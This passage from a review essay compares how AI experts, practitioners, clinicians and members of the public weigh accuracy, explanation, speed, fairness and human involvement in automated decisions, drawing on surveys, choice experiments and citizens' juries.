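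The analysis based on people compares respondents who are generally worried about AI with those who are generally relaxed about it. The analysis based on statements compares different uses of AI, which is closer to what a regulator does when deciding which uses to allow. This second analysis provides little evidence that experts care less about risk than the public does.

### Different forecasts from similar views of the present

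Some experts and members of the public agree about what AI can do now but not about what it will do soon. The AI company Anthropic asked its staff and US adults mostly the same questions in August 2026. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

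According to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults, and the two groups had similar views of AI's present abilities. They therefore disagree mainly about the pace of change. A briefing that only explained what current systems can do would probably not resolve that disagreement, though it may close other gaps between experts and the public.

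In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was very similar in strength. The staff and the public seem to reason alike about jobs but start from different expectations. But this link is a belief about the economy. The survey can detect differences in such beliefs, but not whether the groups would differ in how they weigh higher unemployment against a benefit such as a cure for a disease.

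Experience may partly explain the difference in forecasts. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. The staff may be more practised, or their work may suit AI better. They all work for a company that sells AI, so they are not a sample of AI experts in general. Some may have joined because they already expected rapid progress.

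Experts' forecasts about AI are sometimes more pessimistic than the public's. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares 5,410 US adults, surveyed in August 2024, with 1,013 experts who had written papers for or spoken at AI conferences. Among the public, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 39% of the experts. But 62% of the experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Many of the experts probably had self-driving vehicles in mind, because greater enthusiasm for AI would not by itself explain why they were more pessimistic than the public about truck drivers.

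### Which values each group put first

An earlier American survey came closer to asking about weights. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 743 US adults chosen to match the census, 755 crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners. Crowdworkers do small paid tasks online, such as labelling the data that developers use to train AI. Most of the practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter. The researchers removed people who had failed more than one attention check, which left 516 US adults, 607 crowdworkers and 140 practitioners.

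Participants first chose the five most important values for AI systems from a list of twelve. The US adults chose safety most often, at 76%, and over 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. The crowdworkers also chose safety, performance and privacy most often. The practitioners' choices were more spread out. They chose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the US adults did, and safety and performance less often.

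A person's ranking depends partly on what they think AI systems lack, which may explain why people who build these systems put less emphasis on performance. A practitioner who believes that most systems work well but treat some groups unfairly would choose fairness, while a member of the public who doubts that the systems work would choose performance. The two might give the same answer about a particular system if they agreed on its faults.

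The participants then rated how important seven of the values were in settings such as a clinic that automatically adjusts treatment plans and a bank that predicts who will repay a loan. After adjusting for factors such as sex, race, education and politics, practitioners rated transparency 0.09 points lower than the US adults did, against a baseline of 0.77, and accountability 0.10 points lower. Transparency is the value closest to explainability, so this result contrasts with the German survey, in which AI researchers were much more favourable to AI that explains its decisions. Together, the two surveys don't establish whether AI specialists value explanation more or less than the public does.

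Finally, the participants said which value developers should put first when two conflicted. Most people in each of the three groups put privacy above both performance and fairness, and safety above both autonomy and transparency. The question about privacy included a note that collecting less sensitive data might make the system's predictions less accurate. Practitioners and the public were therefore both prepared to give up some accuracy, though for privacy rather than for an explanation.

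Practitioners and US adults disagreed most about whether to choose fairness or performance. The US adults were split almost equally, while practitioners leaned more towards fairness. But 52% of the practitioners described themselves as liberal, compared with 26% of the US adults, and liberals in general were more likely to choose fairness. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that politics explains about 27% of the difference in how the two groups evaluated fairness. Once they allowed for politics and other characteristics, the remaining difference in the choice between fairness and performance was small enough to be due to chance.

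Answers depended more on the setting than on whether the participant was a practitioner. Participants tended to put performance first in the clinic and fairness first in the bank. Practitioners favoured fairness more than other participants did, but the difference between the two settings was about four times as large. The British juries' votes also depended on the setting.

These forced choices are better evidence about weights than the rankings or ratings, because everyone had to accept a loss. But the questions left out the size of the loss. One person may have pictured privacy lowering accuracy by one percentage point and another by ten, so an apparent difference in weights could still be a difference in beliefs about the size of the loss.

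### Who expects to gain

In Pew's surveys, 76% of AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them. Among US adults, 24% expected to benefit and 43% expected to be harmed, and the rest were unsure. This difference may help explain why 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. These answers aren't enough to tell how much it explains, because people who expect AI to be good for the country will probably expect to share in the benefits.

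Comparing experts with different employers separates the effect of having a stake in AI from the effect of knowing about it a little better. Among experts at private companies, 39% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of experts at universities and 59% of the public. University researchers presumably know about as much about AI as company researchers, so knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference between them. The company experts are not more trusting in general either, since the two groups had similar confidence in the government. People in companies may have grown to trust their employers, may have a reason to defend them, or may have taken the job because they already trusted the industry.

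Experts' views also differed by sex. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The difference was smaller among the public, where 22% of men and 12% of women expected this. The gap between experts and the public was therefore 41 points among men and 24 among women. The experts' overall figure of 56% suggests that about three-quarters of them were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%.

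The two groups agreed more about control and regulation. Similar shares of experts (57%) and the public (55%) wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and more than half of each group worried that government regulation would not go far enough. Evidently, people can be optimistic about AI and still want limits on it. But "more control", like "a human in the loop", is ambiguous. It could mean refusing an automated decision, contesting it or having a person check it.

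Among both experts and the public, 55% were extremely or very concerned about bias in decisions made by AI. The survey question mentioned bias, as did the Australian jury's instructions.

Among the public, 57% were highly concerned that AI would lead to less connection between people, compared with 37% of the experts. A person's concern depends both on how likely they think this loss is and on how much it would matter to them, and the question can't separate the two. The question also isn't specifically about AI making decisions. Someone might worry about lonely teenagers talking to chatbots but not object to a computer deciding a benefits claim.

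Medical care produced one of the widest gaps between experts and the public. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 84% of experts and 44% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on it. This American gap is consistent with the German survey, where the public rated medical diagnosis well above the other kinds of decision, because people can be keener on AI in medicine than in recruitment and still be much less keen than experts are.

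Many Americans have hopes for medical AI despite the gap. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans for the first of its Public Record surveys, 48% ranked curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI, more than chose any other hope. People can want AI to find a cure and still be uneasy about its use in a doctor's office.

The public's overall attitude toward AI has changed little since Pew compared it with that of experts. In August 2024, 51% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 11% were more excited. In June 2026, the figures were 52% and 9% (Pew Research Center, 2026). Of the experts in the 2024 survey, 15% were more concerned and 47% more excited.

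### Patients and physicians with similar reasons

These surveys all compare the public with people who work on AI. Doctors are also experts, and when they and their patients considered a specific tool, they gave similar reasons for trusting it. Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health*, analysed interviews with 18 patients, 14 physicians and 6 nurse coordinators at American medical centres. The interviews were about a planned system that would predict how long a patient with advanced heart failure would survive after receiving an implanted heart pump.

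Patients and physicians both cared most about whether the system's predictions were accurate, but physicians talked about statistical measures and patients about whether the system was right or wrong. Both groups wanted developers to test the system on new patients, and asked whether the data behind it came from enough people and from people like the patient. They were also more likely to trust the system if medical professionals they respected endorsed it.

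Many in both groups wanted to know which information about a patient had influenced the prediction. Physicians considered this particularly important when the system contradicted their own judgement. But some said they cared less about how the system worked than about how well it had been tested, which qualifies the earlier survey's impression that most physicians prefer explainable AI. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues distinguish between explaining where a system's data came from and explaining how its calculations work. Patients and physicians mostly wanted to know where the data came from. A hospital could tell them that even for a deep neural network, so the "no explanation" option given to the British juries may have ruled out more than necessary.

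The groups disagreed on some points. Patients in particular argued that a prediction could not account for a person's determination to change their habits, and some put more trust in prayer. Physicians also disagreed with one another about how accurate a prediction should be. Some would accept about 70% and others wanted at least 90%, and some wanted higher accuracy for a prediction that would influence whether to operate than for one that would guide care afterwards.

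These interviews can show which reasons people give, but not how many people in each group would give up accuracy for an explanation. They are still evidence against a general gap between experts and laypeople, because the two groups had very different knowledge and stakes. In interviews that Brauner and colleagues cite with 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts, both groups also wanted human oversight in high-stakes uses such as healthcare.

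The heart patients, however, had experience that most members of the public who answer surveys about medical AI lack. Seventeen of the 18 already had the pump, so they had faced the decision the system was meant to inform. The researchers also recruited them through physicians and nurses, and some of their ideas about evidence may have come from the people treating them.

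## Choice experiments on accuracy, explanation, speed and human contact

The heart patients and their physicians explained what would make them trust a system, but nobody asked them how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation. Choice experiments are designed to measure such trade-offs. Researchers ask people to choose repeatedly between systems that differ in several features, then calculate from the choices how much each feature mattered. Nearly all participants so far have been members of the public who had not deliberated.

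### How choices reveal weights

Suppose a benefits office is buying software, and researchers ask people to choose between two systems at a time. Each system is either 80% or 90% accurate, and either gives reasons or does not. A computer sets both features at random. These invented figures show how often people chose each kind of system when it appeared.

| | Gives reasons | Gives no reasons | Average |
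|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate | 70% | 55% | 62.5% |
| 80% accurate | 45% | 30% | 37.5% |
| Average | 57.5% | 42.5% | 50% |

On average, the extra 10 points of accuracy raise a system's chances of being chosen by 25 percentage points, and giving reasons raises them by 15. Researchers call these figures average marginal component effects. If every point of accuracy is worth the same, each adds 2.5 percentage points, so reasons are worth 6 points of accuracy. An 84% accurate system that gives reasons would then be chosen as often as a 90% accurate one that doesn't. If reasons were worth only 3 points of accuracy to doctors in the same experiment, doctors would value reasons half as much as the public does, relative to accuracy.

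The effects also depend on the range of options. If the systems had been 85% and 90% accurate, accuracy would have added only 12.5 points. Reasons would then have seemed more important than accuracy, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

### Accuracy against explanation

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and the UK. Most of the studies asked how important it was for people to be able to understand an AI system's decisions, even if the system was accurate. In the first study, at least three-quarters of the 170 participants gave this the highest importance rating, 5, for parole decisions, while the median rating for organising photos was 2. Ratings did not differ significantly between systems that decided by themselves and systems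 that only advised a person.

In samples that resembled the American and British populations, participants rated explanations about 1.5 points more important for high-stakes uses of AI than for low-stakes ones, and about 0.6 points more important for uses that ration something scarce than for other uses. To separate the two influences, the researchers varied stakes and scarcity within five uses: allocating vaccines, sending help after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and filling standby seats on flights. Higher stakes and scarcity each independently increased the importance of an explanation. In another study, participants considered explanations almost equally important at every level of accuracy described, from 60% to 90%.

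Participants in two studies then had to trade accuracy against explainability by moving a slider between a system that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate". Negative numbers in the table mean a preference for accuracy.

| | Smaller study | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 112 online workers | 1,344 people resembling the US population |
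| Combinations of stakes and scarcity each person saw | All four | One |
| Average position | −0.36 | −0.32 |
| Shift when stakes were high | −0.42 (effect size 0.12) | −0.28 (effect size 0.06) |
| Shift when resources were scarce | −0.30 (effect size 0.09) | −0.15 (effect size 0.03) |

People therefore favoured accuracy, and did so more strongly in the conditions that had made them rate explanations as more important. Both results are possible because, when more is at stake, people can want both a better explanation and a more accurate decision, and the wish for accuracy can grow faster. But all of these effect sizes are below 0.2, which researchers usually call small. In an extra experiment where participants were not told how far stakes and scarcity could vary, the effect of scarcity was no longer significant.

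The overall preference for accuracy was also modest. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 60% would fall on the accuracy side. This is surprising, because a system with no accuracy is useless however well anyone can explain it. People may have been willing to give up much accuracy, or may have stayed near the middle because they were unsure. The slider had no figures on it, so its positions don't show how much accuracy people would give up. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive.

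Ratings can even put the uses in the opposite order from choices. Holm and Ploug (2023), in *Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts*, asked 643 Danes how important it was that a human could explain a system's decision. They rated this most important in medical diagnosis, ahead of police investigations of burglaries and parking tickets. The British jurors, who had to give up accuracy to get explanations, were least willing to do so in medicine. Holm and Ploug note that their design can't reveal trade-offs. Their participants also rated every other safeguard as important in every setting, as people may well do when they don't have to give anything up in return.

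### Explanation in criminal justice

The British jurors favoured explanation over accuracy for offenders, who could face prosecution after a wrong decision. This is odd if high stakes push people towards accuracy, but it doesn't directly conflict with the results of Nussberger and colleagues' trade-off studies, because none of the five uses they tested was in criminal justice. The difference could come from the subject, from doubts about predicting behaviour, or from the jurors' days of deliberation.

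An online experiment with 468 people, most of them in the UK, helps separate these possibilities. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) offered participants almost the same three systems that the juries had considered. Each participant chose one on behalf of an organisation, for a single use, without deliberation. The criminal justice scenario again involved selecting offenders for rehabilitation.

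| Use | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting an eye disease | 26% | 33% | 41% |
| Criminal justice | 36% | 34% | 30% |
| Credit scoring | 39% | 34% | 27% |
| Hiring | 39% | 34% | 27% |

These percentages, calculated from Hunsicker and colleagues' regression, are for participants who saw error rates and did not have to justify their choice. The criminal justice percentages are close to the jurors' votes, which were 42% for full explanation and 22% for none. With only 36 jurors, the difference between the two groups could easily be chance. People evidently want explanations in criminal justice even without five days of discussion.

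The bigger difference is in medicine, where 86% of jurors chose the unexplained system for stroke, compared with 41% of the online participants for eye disease. Deliberation may have caused this, since jurors heard that stroke patients seldom ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. But stroke is also an emergency, whereas the eye system predicts a disease that usually develops over years.

The odds of choosing a more accurate system were 40% lower in criminal justice than in medicine, and 47% lower in hiring and credit scoring. However, the area of use and the other experimental conditions together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices, and most of the disagreement was between people considering the same use.

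Doubt about the accuracy figures may have strengthened the jurors' preference for explanation. Several jurors doubted that any system could predict reoffending, and van der Veer and colleagues quote one who thought accuracy mattered less because the data were subjective. A juror might expect the "95% accurate" system to be right only 80% of the time, but trust the 75% figure for the explained one. For that juror, choosing full explanations would mean 50 extra errors per 1,000 cases, not 200, so they could vote for explanation even if they cared about accuracy as much as anyone else. But doubts about predicting reoffending can't be the general reason people want explanations, because Hunsicker and colleagues' participants wanted them at least as much in credit scoring, where lenders can check who repaid.

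In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) found that Americans chose accuracy over freedom from bias at least as often in criminal justice as in three other areas. Accuracy came first for 80% in prison sentencing, 78% in medical insurance, 75% in mortgages and 68% in hiring, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The choice may have been tilted towards accuracy, because the example of bias was a system that favoured brunettes, which may have seemed less serious than racial bias, and the least biased option gave "highly incorrect" results. Even so, the similar results across the four scenarios suggest that the jurors may have valued explanation more in criminal justice, rather than accuracy less.

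Some of them may really have wanted human contact. One group in Manchester expected the explained system to lead to more interaction with officers, who would take feelings and remorse into account. A set of "if-then" rules doesn't guarantee such interaction, and an officer could have the same conversation with an offender whichever system the police used.

### When no system is worse than a doctor

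Some choice experiments seem to show that the public values explanation far more than accuracy, even in medicine. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked 1,027 Danes twelve times to choose one of three medical systems or reject all three. They gave the most weight, 46.8%, to whether the doctor or the system was responsible for the final decision. Explanation received 27.3%, testing for discrimination 14.8% and performance only 6.6%. Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025) adapted the experiment for 596 people in Singapore in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. Responsibility again came first, at 31.5%, and explanation second, at 27.7%, while the quality of the system's suggestions received about 9%.

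The range of options explains much of this. Every system in both experiments performed at least as well as a doctor, so nobody had to accept care worse than a doctor's to get an explanation. Ploug and colleagues concede that including worse systems would probably have given performance more weight. The best explanation offered was also only as good as a doctor's, which is a lower standard than tracing every step of a calculation.

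In the Danish results, each level of a feature has a score, and a system's scores add up to a measure of how attractive it is. A system that performs as well as a doctor and is equally explainable scores 0.79 (−0.32 for performance plus 1.11 for explanation). A system that performs significantly better than a doctor but gives no explanation scores −0.57 (0.27 minus 0.84). The Danes would therefore usually prefer the explainable system.

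A system as good as a doctor but harder to explain, the nearest equivalent of the juries' 85% system, scores −0.59. The better, unexplained system scores −0.57, so an average Dane would have been nearly indifferent between them. The stroke jurors preferred the unexplained system by 31 votes to 5. They had heard evidence about strokes and knew that this system would prevent 100 errors per 1,000 patients, whereas the Danes were told only that it was "significantly better". Either the evidence or the specific figure could have made accuracy matter more to the jurors.

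### Speed against wrongful refusals

Someone who needs welfare benefits may gain from a quick decision even if the system makes more mistakes. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) measured how people weigh speed against accuracy. In their first study, 987 American participants, a fifth of whom were claiming benefits, compared a public servant who would take eight weeks with an AI program that was one to six weeks faster but made 5% to 30% more wrongful refusals. Participants rated all 36 combinations of speed and error from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

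On average, participants would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals to get decisions a week sooner. That means about 24 more people in every 1,000 who are eligible would lose money they were entitled to. In the second study, 1,462 people in the UK considered Universal Credit, a benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes, and would accept an increase of 5 percentage points for each week saved.

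The British participants were not necessarily twice as tolerant of errors, because the public servant in their study took four weeks rather than eight, which made a week a quarter of the wait instead of an eighth. In both countries, people gave up about 0.2 points of accuracy for each 1% cut in the wait. A third study, which described waiting times in percentages, produced roughly the same figure. People may have been thinking about the proportion of the wait they would save, although getting the money a week sooner matters to a claimant who can't buy food, whether the full wait is four weeks or eight.

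These figures depend on how participants understood the question. "5% more false rejections" could mean 5 more refusals per 100 eligible people, which is how Dong and colleagues treat it, or 5% more than the current number, which might be only one or two per 100. The exchange rates describe which combinations people liked equally, not whether they wanted the AI. Someone could trade speed for accuracy consistently and still prefer a public servant every time.

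Claimants were less willing than others to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points out of 100 in the US and 5.7 in the UK. The US gap ranged from almost zero to about 13 points, and was widest when the AI was only slightly faster and slightly less accurate.

Dong and colleagues also asked some participants to answer as a member of the other group would. American non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use the AI by 6.4 points. In the UK, participants earned an extra 3 pence for each prediction within 5 points of the other group's average, but non-claimants still overestimated by 4.2 points. The American non-claimants' predictions were about the same as their own group's real answers, while the British non-claimants allowed for only about a quarter of the real difference between the groups. Both groups of non-claimants seem to have assumed that claimants thought much like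 them, which matters when organisers decide whom to invite to a mini-public.

British claimants predicted non-claimants' answers to within a point. American claimants, who were not paid for accuracy, were off by 4.8 points, almost as much as non-claimants were when predicting claimants' answers. The evidence that claimants understand non-claimants better than the reverse therefore comes mainly from the UK. Dong and colleagues found no sign that British non-claimants predicted better if they had claimed other benefits or knew a claimant.

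In the third study, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs. Halving the wait raised a program's chances of being chosen by 19 percentage points among non-claimants and 11 among claimants. A 50% higher chance of wrongful refusal lowered its chances by 64 points among non-claimants and 58 among claimants. Across all the levels tested, claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, and accuracy about 9% less. More careless answering by claimants would not alone explain this pattern, because it should have reduced both weights by a similar proportion.

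Claimants cared less about speed than non-claimants did, which is surprising because claimants are the ones waiting for the money. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise. Contact with a caseworker could be one of them, but the study couldn't test this because every program in it was an AI.

### What people would pay for a human decision

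When the AI in the British welfare study was exactly as fast and accurate as the public servant, the average answer was 45.4, just on the human side of the midpoint. Bosri and colleagues found a larger preference for human decisions among 777 Americans, who each judged one scenario. Before seeing any trade-offs, participants said how acceptable it would be for an employee or an automated system to make the assessment.

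People preferred human decisions in three of the four scenarios. In hiring, 76% found the human assessment acceptable and 44% the automated one. The figures were 73% and 46% for mortgages, and 46% and 33% for prison sentences. In medical insurance they were almost equal, at 49% and 48%.

Participants valued people who could look beyond the data. An employee might notice an applicant's social skills, or see that an immigrant with a short credit history was not a bad risk. But participants also worried that employees could be prejudiced or in a bad mood and, in mortgages and insurance, under pressure to meet quotas.

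Human involvement mattered much less in an experiment on permits. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, surveyed 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. Participants chose between pairs of systems for processing work visas and residents' parking permits. Some considered parking rules that left officials little discretion, and others need-based rules that left them a lot. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to or subtracted from a system's chance of being chosen.

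| Change | Work visa | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost per application rises from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Cost per application rises from £10 to £1,000 | −20 | Not offered | Not offered |
| Applicants can't appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
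| Official's share of the decision rises from none to 25% | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Official's share of the decision rises from none to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |

For visas, raising accuracy from 80% to 90% added 8 points, twice as much as giving an official three-quarters of the decision. That much human involvement therefore had about the same effect as a 5-point gain in accuracy. Horvath and colleagues infer that people prefer to limit the human share to 25% when officials have wide discretion over parking permits. People might well fear favouritism in such cases, but the result is significant only at the 10% level, which allows up to a one in ten chance of a false positive if there is no real effect.

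Participants may also have judged each line of the description separately. The algorithm's accuracy mattered about as much to them whatever the official's share of the decision, although it should matter less when the official makes most of the decision. The descriptions didn't include the officials' accuracy.

### Deciding, checking and listening

These results differ partly because the human does something different in each experiment. Bosri and colleagues compared assessment by a person with assessment by a system and gave no figures for accuracy, speed or cost, so participants could imagine a thoughtful employee and a crude program. In the permits experiment, an official processed every application, even when the algorithm made 100% of the decision, so every option would have satisfied someone who only wanted a person to handle their case. The small effects there show the value of giving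 the official a larger share of the decision. The experiment did not measure the value of having an official involved at all.

The Danish and Singaporean experiments varied who was responsible for the decision. A responsible doctor might make the decision or only check and approve the system's recommendation. Either way, patients have someone to blame, which may be why responsibility mattered so much more than the official's share of a permit decision. A doctor who can be blamed also has a reason to check properly.

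Results on another check, the right to appeal, seem to conflict. Removing it lowered support for a permit system by 9 to 12 points, but in the British welfare study, telling participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant had no significant effect on their preferences. The permits experiment often showed systems with and without an appeal side by side, whereas each welfare participant saw only one version. People may notice a safeguard more when they can also see a system that lacks it. Similarly, Nussberger and colleagues found that the effects of stakes and scarcity shrank when each person saw only one combination.

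Staff can also listen to patients while an AI makes the diagnosis. In *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, 52.9% of American respondents chose a human doctor and 47.1% an AI clinic. Some read that the clinic's staff would listen carefully to their values and goals, and that the visit would include a 45-minute interview. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either, this would raise the chance of choosing the AI clinic from 50% to about 56%. Learning that studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists would raise it to about 60%, so being listened to had more than half the effect of proven accuracy.

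Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, came closest to comparing different human roles directly. At a self-service kiosk, 43 people renewed an identity card and applied for social housing. For some the AI decided alone, for others a human supervised it, and for the rest a human decided with its advice. The ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but with about 14 people in each, the study could have detected only a very large difference. In interviews, participants said they wanted oversight to be more than symbolic. They also wanted a conversation before the decision to describe their circumstances, and another afterwards to help them appeal.

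A housing office could meet most of these wishes without having a person make every decision. A caseworker could record the applicant's circumstances, software could decide, and a second caseworker with the authority to change the result could hear appeals. This would cost more and take longer than software alone. None of these experiments included a choice between that arrangement and a human decision, or varied who delivered the result.

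### Few experiments with professionals

Few choice experiments put the same trade-offs to both professionals and the public. Hunsicker and colleagues asked members of the public to choose a system for an organisation, as a hospital manager or lender would. Dong and colleagues compared claimants with non-claimants, not with the caseworkers who decide claims.

In Bosri and colleagues' sample, 12% of participants said they worked in machine learning. In the medical insurance scenario, these practitioners found automated decisions more acceptable than other participants did. The two groups did not differ significantly on automated decisions in the other three scenarios, or on human decisions in any of the four. With only about 23 practitioners per scenario and eight comparisons, the one significant result could be chance. The comparison also covers only how acceptable the groups found each kind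 of decision, not how they traded accuracy against other aims.

Differences within the public hint at how knowledge affects preferences. In the permits experiment, people who were better at recognising examples of AI did not value human involvement significantly more or less than others. Hunsicker and colleagues found almost no link between people's self-rated knowledge of AI and their choice of system, but people who enjoy exploring how technology works chose systems with explanations more often. In Denmark, the most educated participants gave performance more weight than the least educated did. Members of the public who know more about AI than others are still far from being experts, but these results give little reason to expect that experts simply want accuracy and laypeople want explanations.

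Most studies of clinicians have used surveys and interviews that don't involve trade-offs. In *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, German anaesthetists and internists considered software that predicts what treatment an unconscious patient would want. They agreed that explanations were necessary, but neither this study nor Diprose and colleagues' survey of physicians shows how many correct predictions clinicians would give up to get them.

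*Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* reports interviews with clinicians about AI that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The clinicians were unsure whether patients would prefer explainable AI, and most pointed out that patients generally don't see the recordings. One had found that explaining results usually made patients more anxious. This is some evidence against van der Veer and colleagues' suggestion that professionals overestimate the public's wish for explanations. Overall, the clinicians thought patients want accurate systems that their doctors can trust, and a clinician who is responsible for what happens to them. The Danish public agreed about responsibility, but gave explanation four times as much weight as performance when every system was at least as good as a doctor.

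## How framing and sampling affect the findings

The Danish public gave explanation four times as much weight as performance when every medical system on offer was at least as good as a doctor. Nearly all the British stroke jurors, who could also choose a system less accurate than a specialist, put accuracy first. Some of this difference may come from the options rather than the people. Organisers frame a question through their choice of scenario, wording, witnesses and options, and this framing can change people's answers without changing their values. Sampling can also affect the result, because people who agree to spend five days on a jury may think differently from those who don't.

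Framing and sampling problems both make it harder to compare the public with experts. If jurors and doctors see different options, that may be why their answers differ. The *Project explAIn* juries are a useful example because their organisers published the materials and acknowledged several weaknesses.

### Scenarios, options and figures

Citizens' Juries c.i.c., the social enterprise that ran the juries, wrote the scenarios with the organisations that paid for them. In both medical scenarios, the system helps to provide treatment that someone badly needs. A medical scenario could instead have involved a system that refuses patients an expensive drug, and those patients would have had as much use for reasons as rejected job applicants do. The votes are therefore better evidence about the stroke and kidney scenarios than about healthcare in general.

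If jurors took the scenarios in the order in which the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute number them, a steady increase in suspicion of AI or in tiredness over the two days can't explain the pattern of their votes. Votes for the unexplained system went from 31 for stroke to 9 for recruitment, back up to 33 for kidneys and down to 8 for criminal justice.

People who are unsure often choose the middle of three options, and some of the 20 jurors who chose the 85% accurate system in recruitment may have done so because they were unsure. Offering a fourth system would have removed the middle option.

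The jurors were also not offered some useful options, so any who would have liked one had to choose something else. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute point out that people who go without the reasons for a decision may still want other information, such as how the system was checked for safety. Van der Veer and colleagues suggest that developers could run a simple model alongside a complex one and show users both results.

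Van der Veer and colleagues chose accuracy levels of 75%, 85% and 95% to give jurors clear and consistent choices, not to match how real systems perform. At those levels, the system with full explanations made one more error for every five people than the most accurate system. If it had been 93% accurate, it would have made only one more error for every fifty people, and many jurors who rejected it might have accepted it. The stroke and kidney votes show that most jurors wouldn't give up 10 or 20 points of accuracy for explanations, but not whether they would give up less.

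The same figures can also give a different impression when they are stated as error rates. Raising accuracy from 75% to 95% increases it by about a quarter but cuts errors by four-fifths. Some participants in Hunsicker and colleagues' online experiment saw error rates, but the experimental conditions explained very little of the variation in choices, so this wording probably made little difference there.

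The organisers had an oversight panel check the materials. The people who designed and ran the juries also took no part in collecting or analysing the qualitative data. This separation reduced the risk that they would read their own opinions into the jurors' reasons, but it couldn't correct a bias in the question.

### Witnesses for patients, witnesses for users

Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that the witnesses in the medical scenarios, a kidney patient and a stroke support worker, represented the people affected, while those in the other scenarios represented the system's users. The table shows how many of the 36 jurors chose the unexplained system in each scenario.

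| | Witness speaks for the people affected | Witness speaks for the system's users |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Stroke 31, kidney 33 | Not tried |
| Other fields | Not tried | Recruitment 9, criminal justice 8 |

The medical scenarios always included a witness for the patients, so we can't tell from the votes whether jurors favoured accuracy because of the field or because of the witness. On average, 32 jurors chose the unexplained system in the medical scenarios and 8.5 in the others. The field might account for the whole gap of 23.5 votes, or it might equally account for 13.5, with the witnesses accounting for the other 10.

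It isn't clear how the witnesses would have affected the votes. Someone waiting for a kidney makes the harm of a failed transplant vivid, which favours accuracy. But an offender who missed out on rehabilitation might have complained that they never learned why, and jurors who heard this could have wanted explanations in criminal justice even more than they did. If so, the choice of witnesses narrowed the gap between the fields.

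Participants in Hunsicker and colleagues' study heard no witnesses and still chose the unexplained system more often in medicine (41%) than in criminal justice, credit scoring or hiring (27% to 30%), so the field itself seems to matter. But that gap is about 13 percentage points, compared with about 65 in the juries. The witnesses, the days of discussion, and the difference between a stroke and a slowly developing eye disease may each explain some of the rest.

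Repeating the jury in a second city didn't show whether the choice of witnesses affected the votes, because both juries heard the same witnesses and had the same facilitators. A further jury could swap the witnesses' roles, hearing from a stroke consultant and a transplant surgeon on the medical scenarios, and from a rejected applicant and a former offender on the others. If the votes stayed the same, the choice of witnesses would not explain them.

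### How one paragraph can change opinions

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested what happens when the description of an AI system stresses its benefits or its risks. They had 1,201 people in the UK, recruited through the online panel Prolific, each read three short texts about taxes, welfare and bail. Some texts described officials doing the work. Others described AI doing it and stressed the benefits, such as efficiency. The rest described the same benefits but added a paragraph about one of three risks: that the government would come to depend on AI and lose its own expertise, that people couldn't fully challenge the AI's decisions, or that nobody could easily see how it made them.

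Participants who read only about the benefits of AI trusted the government more than those who read about officials, with average scores of 3.71 and 3.21. But they also felt more strongly that they were losing control over important decisions, by 0.36 points on a scale of 1 to 7. Adding a risk raised this sense of lost control further, to an average of between 5.36 and 5.43 depending on the risk, compared with 4.14 among participants who read about officials. Participants who read about a risk also trusted the government less than those who read about officials, and between 66% and 71% of them wanted the state to use less AI.

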